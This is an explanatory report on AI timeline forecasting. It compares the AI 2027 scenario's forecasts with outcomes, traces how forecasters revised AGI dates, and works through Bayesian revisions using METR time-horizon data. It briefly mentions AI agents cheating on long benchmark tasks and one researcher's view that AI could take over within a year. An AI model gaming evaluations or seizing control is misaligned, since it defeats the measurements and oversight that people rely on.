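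The average hides large differences between measures:

- Revenue ran ahead. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.
- SWE-bench Verified was much too fast. The scenario had scores going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.
- METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.
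- The size of the largest training run had probably not grown since GPT-4.5 in February 2025, though companies disclose so little that Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure.
- China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made them a high priority, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026.
- Public attention to AI was the group's biggest miss, by its own account, although it suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure it.

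The speed-up of AI research was also far behind the scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. This measure matters most for the rest of the scenario, because the leap to superintelligence depends on it. But in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Either research sped up suddenly in the autumn, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong. Both rely on judgement because nobody measures the speed-up directly, so a single figure for progress relative to the scenario deserves less trust than the comparisons of revenue or test scores.

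The group also graded its own predictions and chose most of the measures. In February, the result would have been 75% if the group had averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories, and 84% if it had taken the median of the individual predictions.

### Forecasts that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By early September, five of them had reached their deadlines and only one had come true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early:

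- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's, that agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so that hospitals should stop training them. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023 (AI Forecast Ledger).

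Todd is kinder to company leaders. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who had allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have done well. This is compatible with the ledger, which contains only five forecasts, selected from the most prominent claims, and lists a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never does. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's own code, according to the company's securities filing. Amodei's forecast was about code in general, so it still missed, but it was closer than "missed" suggests.

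Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is one of the boldest company forecasts, and it can be checked within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a precise version of the prediction and rated it about 6% likely.

Apart from revenue forecasts, the forecasts with dates that were too early were mostly about how people would respond to AI: whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists, whether Americans would name technology as their main worry, and whether Beijing would reorganise its AI companies. Forecasts of what AI could do mostly had dates that were too late. A forecaster who corrects for this by making every date earlier will probably make forecasts of people's responses less accurate.

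### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Forecasters have changed direction twice in three years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which follows a number of individuals, found that they moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, when only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. An ideal forecaster's next change shouldn't be predictable, so a group that moves together is probably reacting to the same few events and to each other.

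The AI Futures Project's medians show the turn most clearly. The August and November rows assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

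The last row is for a harder milestone, so the change is larger than it looks. A company that didn't need human researchers would almost certainly not need human programmers either. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder must therefore have moved from January 2030 to 2027 or earlier, a change of at least two years in under three months. Kokotajlo moved less, since he had already given even odds in August that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

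Lifland and colleagues used several forecasting methods in November. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required runs to match the smaller speed-up they assumed for May. The evidence behind all of these dates comes largely from one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

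Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. He also thought many forecasters were making changes they should have made months before. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, went further than most and said that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. He had once lost a bet with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about the Olympiad gold medal.

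Journalists have often misreported these changes. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected several articles in January, and the group changed its website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default instead of Lifland's. Journalists can easily report an old date for one milestone as a new date for another, so a quoted year is hard to interpret without knowing who made the forecast, for which milestone and in which month.

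The medians in large surveys have moved more slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a survey from a 2018 paper gave a median date of 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than a smaller group had given in 2022. Sceptics point out that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever asked, and 2047 was 24 years away. But that habit can't explain why the median moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

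### Why the dates are still decades apart

| Group | Asked or published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
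| Metaculus, a forecasting platform (AI Forecast Ledger) | Still open in August 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

Part of the gap arises because the milestones differ. "Weakly general" AI is much easier to achieve than the institute's AGI, which has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date therefore depends on the slowest occupation. Most of the panel also has to agree that the milestone has been reached.

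The panel's medians are also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057.

The panel is less sceptical about AI's effects than that suggests. In the same survey, experts on average gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as agriculture did, and another 11% that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many experts seem to think AI could transform society without passing such a demanding test.

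Everyone on the panel forecast the same milestone for METR's time horizon, so definitions can't explain their answers. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that would happen in September 2027, and at METR's January pace, in March 2027. Reaching eight hours only at the start of 2030 implies a doubling time of about a year and a half. Yet the same experts assumed seven months in their forecast for the end of 2026. Either they expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they didn't check the two forecasts against each other.

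The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic and before most of the year's results in mathematics. Its forecasts had been shifting slightly in the same direction as everyone else's. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.2 over nine months, and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

Forecasters disagree most deeply about what agents' results mean. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that panelists with similar forecasts gave very different reasons. Some thought high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others expected better agents to let companies earn far more without hiring anyone. Epoch AI similarly contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who argued that AGI was decades away,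 largely because he thought benchmarks were a poor guide to the remaining distance. Two such forecasters can predict next year's benchmark scores equally well and still be decades apart on AGI. Only a different kind of evidence can bring their forecasts closer, such as agents taking over whole jobs or speeding up research outside the company that built them.

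## How much should an earlier forecast be revised?

A forecaster should revise a date only to the extent that new evidence is more likely under one view of the future than under another. The same result can therefore justify a large revision for one forecaster and almost none for another.

### The rule

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the revision. For two rival hypotheses, A and B,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

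The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under hypothesis A divided by its probability under hypothesis B. If a result is three times as likely under A as under B, even odds become 3 to 1 in favour of A, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 75%. If the result is equally likely under both, the odds stay the same, however impressive the result is. Progress that a forecaster already expected therefore changes the forecast very little.

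The starting odds also affect how far a forecast should move, and someone who was undecided should move furthest. After the same 3-to-1 evidence, someone who gave A a 5% chance should raise it to 14%, and someone who gave it 80% should raise it to 92%.

### Two trends and two readings

In November 2025, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours. Suppose a forecaster at the time gave even odds to a slow trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, and a fast trend, in which it doubles every four months.

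| | Slow trend predicts | Fast trend predicts | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (2.5 months later) | 6.4 hours | 7.7 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2026 (12 months later) | 16 hours | 40 hours | About 40 hours |

The forecaster also has to know how noisy the readings are. For Opus 4.6, the February model, METR's corrected 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, the typical error is about a quarter of that, or 0.9 doublings. The likelihood ratio in favour of the fast trend is then

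e^((s² − f²) ÷ (2 × 0.9²))

where s and f are the numbers of doublings by which the reading missed the slow and fast predictions.

Opus 4.6's measured 12-hour time horizon differed from the slow trend's prediction by 0.91 doublings and from the fast trend's by 0.64. Because the result was almost as surprising on the fast trend as on the slow one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3 to 1 in favor of the fast trend, which raises its probability from 50% to about 57%.

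Taken alone, the November reading is more informative because the two predictions had been moving apart for a year. It matched the fast prediction and missed the slow one by 1.29 doublings, so with the same typical error of 0.9 doublings, it favours the fast trend by 2.8 to 1. If the typical error were 0.5 doublings, the ratio would be 27 to 1, so better measurements can matter more to a forecast than better models.

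If the milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, getting there from 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which is about 23 months on the fast trend and 40 on the slow one. The expected wait is 31 months at even odds and 27 months at odds of 3 to 1 for the fast trend, so a year's evidence about the pace moves the forecast date four months earlier.

### The calculation with METR's current figures

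The four- and seven-month trends are rounded. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. METR's figure for the period since 2019 is 196 days. Using these figures instead of the rounded ones brings the two trends' predictions closer together.

| Step | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196 days |
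|---|---|---|
| Doublings expected in a year | 2.83 | 1.86 |
| Horizon expected in November 2026 | 36 hours | 18 hours |
| Distance from the 40-hour reading | 0.17 doublings | 1.14 doublings |
| Probability after the reading | 69% | 31% |
| Wait from 40 to 2,000 hours | 24 months | 36 months |

The likelihood ratio is now 2.2 to 1, and the expected wait falls from 30 months to 28. ErnestScribbler found that METR's intervals become 14% wider when they include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. With that much extra noise, the ratio drops to 1.8 to 1. Cheating adds further doubt. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

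The starting point also matters. From Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the four-month trend gives 57 hours for November and the seven-month trend gives 29. The November reading of 40 hours is about halfway between them in doublings, so it favours neither. February's jump and November's level partly reflect the same growth, so they are not fully separate evidence of a faster pace.

The four-month revision also assumes that the 40-hour measurement is accurate. If the slow trend is right, the true horizon is probably nearer 16 hours, and the measurement was high by chance. The wait under the slow trend is then 49 months instead of 40, and the expected wait falls from about 36 months to 29 at odds of 3 to 1. This revision of about seven months is larger, but the forecast date is still later than it would be if the 40-hour measurement were accurate.

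### Greenblatt in August 2025

Progress that is fast by historical standards can also be a reason to lengthen a timeline, if it is slower than the forecaster had feared. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce a very fast year, with a 50% horizon of 8 hours by about August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He still lengthened his timeline, because the jump he had feared didn't happen.

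He reduced the chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change moves the odds from about 1:3 to about 1:6, which means he treated the year's results as nearly twice as likely if full automation comes after 2028 as if it comes sooner.

The later date moved less, because the evidence mainly counted against very fast progress. To reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, horizons would have had to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance. He then expected perhaps two more years before AI could do all research engineering, and another three to 18 months before it could do all AI research. But steady growth above the old trend made him more confident that progress would continue for years, which partly offset the evidence against early dates.

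One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI may have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. That objection lowers the likelihood ratio, because a cheap model would have disappointed him even if progress were very fast. The objection looks stronger in hindsight. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon to double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. From 40 hours in November 2026, it needs only one more doubling to reach two working weeks, and even at his slower pace that would happen in spring 2027.

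By March 2026 he had reversed the change. Opus 4.5 and a new OpenAI coding model had exceeded his expectations, but he didn't update much on that alone, since some models will always be above the trend. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. According to Redwood Research, he now put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, on his original definition, at perhaps 26%, almost exactly where he had started. A forecaster who follows the evidence will sometimes move one way and then back, so the reversal doesn't make the August revision a mistake.

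### Cotra in March 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because the recent pace might be faster. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, half her median forecast for the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her guess for December to over 100 hours on the kind of task METR uses, if anyone could measure it.

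Given the November reading of 40 hours, 100 hours looks too high. Even at one doubling every 3.6 months, 40 hours would grow to only about 50 by the end of December. The reading could be off by a factor of two, so 100 is still possible, but so far the outcome is close to the top of Cotra's January range, which has fit the year better than her revision.

The revision probably went too far because it started from too high an estimate. A time horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach nearly 100 hours by December. But METR measured only 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 when it excluded the public tasks, and at the same pace that would grow to about 41 hours in November. Cotra had warned in the same article against taking the 12 hours literally. The large software projects that had also impressed her were mostly better specified than METR's tasks.

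In January, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. Although she had more than quadrupled her forecast for the horizon by March, she again thought 10% was about right, because she still thought agents lacked research judgement and creativity.

### Reasons for a larger revision

A faster trend that lasts is the best reason to revise a forecast further. One unusual model may be a fluke, but independent likelihood ratios multiply, so four surprises with ratios of 1.5 to 1 combine to about 5 to 1. A run of surprises also makes one-off explanations less plausible. After the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, Todd considered four explanations for its apparent jump: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that make growth superexponential, and AI speeding up research. He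 favoured the first two, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times as large. A company can't increase model size that much every two months.

Todd also calculated in advance that Mythos's 80% horizon should be about 6 hours if the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested. METR later measured 3 hours 6 minutes, more than twice Opus 4.6's figure but only about half of Todd's. A test like this is especially useful because nobody can adjust the prediction after seeing the result.

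Feedback is a reason to add a third hypothesis, in which progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, going from 40 to 2,000 hours takes about 18 months, compared with 23 if every doubling takes four months. If a forecaster at 3 to 1 for the fast trend moves half of that trend's probability to the accelerating version, the expected wait falls from 27 months to 25. The effect is modest because the example has fewer than six doublings left. Acceleration matters far more for milestones further away, such as superintelligence.

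METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is the main evidence for feedback, and Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In response, Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, revised his forecast strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He divides the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

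Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second has strengthened less, because a doubling in the pace of progress rules out only the view that a lack of computing power would stop any gain at once. Computing power could still become the limit later. The third is slightly stronger, since some of the recent progress seems to have been easy to make. Anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration has to consider the third link stronger instead, because something else must have made progress faster. Davidson thinks progress may or may not keep accelerating after full automation.

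Forecasters' record of underestimating test scores is another reason to move further. Greenblatt had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, then raised this to about 20 times. But a forecaster should correct for this bias only once, and the correction should be specific to the forecasts it affects. Greenblatt overestimated progress in early 2025, and Cotra's March figure now looks too high, so raising every forecast by a fixed amount would have made some of them worse.

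### Reasons for a smaller revision

Most benchmarks rise together because the same few models produce the scores. If three independent indicators each favoured the fast trend by 3 to 1, together they would favour it by 27 to 1. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the combined ratio would be only about 3.6 to 1.

Most of the evidence also comes from tasks that a program can check. Greenblatt thought that agents' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act, perhaps because judgement depends mainly on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. He estimated that progress in pretraining was two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If a milestone needs 5.6 doublings of an ability that improves at half or a third of the fast pace, the wait is 45 to 68 months instead of 23. METR's open-ended tests in November and Naam's comparison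 with work inside OpenAI and Google both make such a gap more plausible.

Nobody knows what horizon a milestone requires, and this uncertainty is larger than the whole revision in the worked example. Cotra suggested in March that very long projects may be collections of shorter ones. A team can divide a month-long project fairly easily, unlike an hour of debugging, and almost has to divide one that takes years. If agents acting as managers could divide the work and keep good enough records, agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size.

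She doubted this would fully work, because planning a six-month project well enough to hand out every piece might take two months. The table shows how much difference it makes, on the fast trend, whether this works.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two weeks) | 1 | 4 months |
| 333 hours (two months) | 3.1 | 12 months |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | 5.6 | 23 months |
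| No horizon is enough without better judgement | Unknown | Unknown |

These waits are based on the 50% horizon, so they would be longer for work that has to be reliable. The last row is a real possibility. Even the top models on Epoch AI's index failed Hong's test, so a forecaster can't assume that higher-scoring models will have whatever these models lack.

### Starting from 2030, 2040 or 2060

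Suppose three forecasters have mean dates for AGI of 2030, 2040 and 2060. We use means rather than medians to keep the arithmetic simple. All three give a mean date of 2029 if agents can reach AGI by continuing to improve as they do now, and 2069 if something essential is missing, such as the ability to learn a job over many months. They disagree only about how likely it is that something is missing.

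The third column of the table shows the effect of the evidence about pace from the worked example, which moves the 2029 date four months earlier and does not change the 2069 date. The fourth column shows the effect of different evidence, which is twice as likely if nothing essential is missing than if something is.

| Original date | Chance that something is missing | Revision from 3-to-1 evidence about pace | Revision from 2-to-1 evidence that nothing is missing |
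|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5% | 4 months earlier | 6 months earlier |
| 2040 | 27.5% | 3 months earlier | 4.6 years earlier |
| 2060 | 77.5% | 1 month earlier | 5.7 years earlier |

A longer time horizon barely affects the 2060 forecaster, who never thought time horizons were the obstacle. Evidence that agents don't need the ability they supposedly lack shifts that person's forecast by years. It shifts the 2030 forecaster's date by only six months, because that forecaster had already assumed agents could manage without it. The larger revision still leaves the 2060 forecaster's average at 2054, but it raises the chance of the early route from 22.5% to 37%. For someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI soon, that change in probability matters more than the average date.

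The 2-to-1 ratio is an illustration, and forecasters have to estimate their own from mixed evidence. Faster research at Anthropic is more likely if little is missing, but the poor evaluation designs that Newsroom America reported are more likely if judgement is a separate obstacle. Someone who thinks these findings balance would use a ratio of 1 to 1 and make no revision in the last column.

A late date should be revised much more if it comes from expecting slow progress on the trend itself. For horizons to grow from 5 hours in November 2025 to 2,000 hours by 2040, they would have to double about every 20 months; to get there by 2060, about every 47 months. On those trends, the horizon in November 2026 would be about 8 and 6 hours respectively. Even with a typical error of 0.9 doublings, a reading of 40 hours favours the four-month trend over them by about 34 to 1 and 100 to 1. Someone who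 chose 2060 because they expected slow progress should therefore give up most of the extra decades. Someone who chose it because of a missing ability can reasonably keep most of them until agents show that ability or manage without it.
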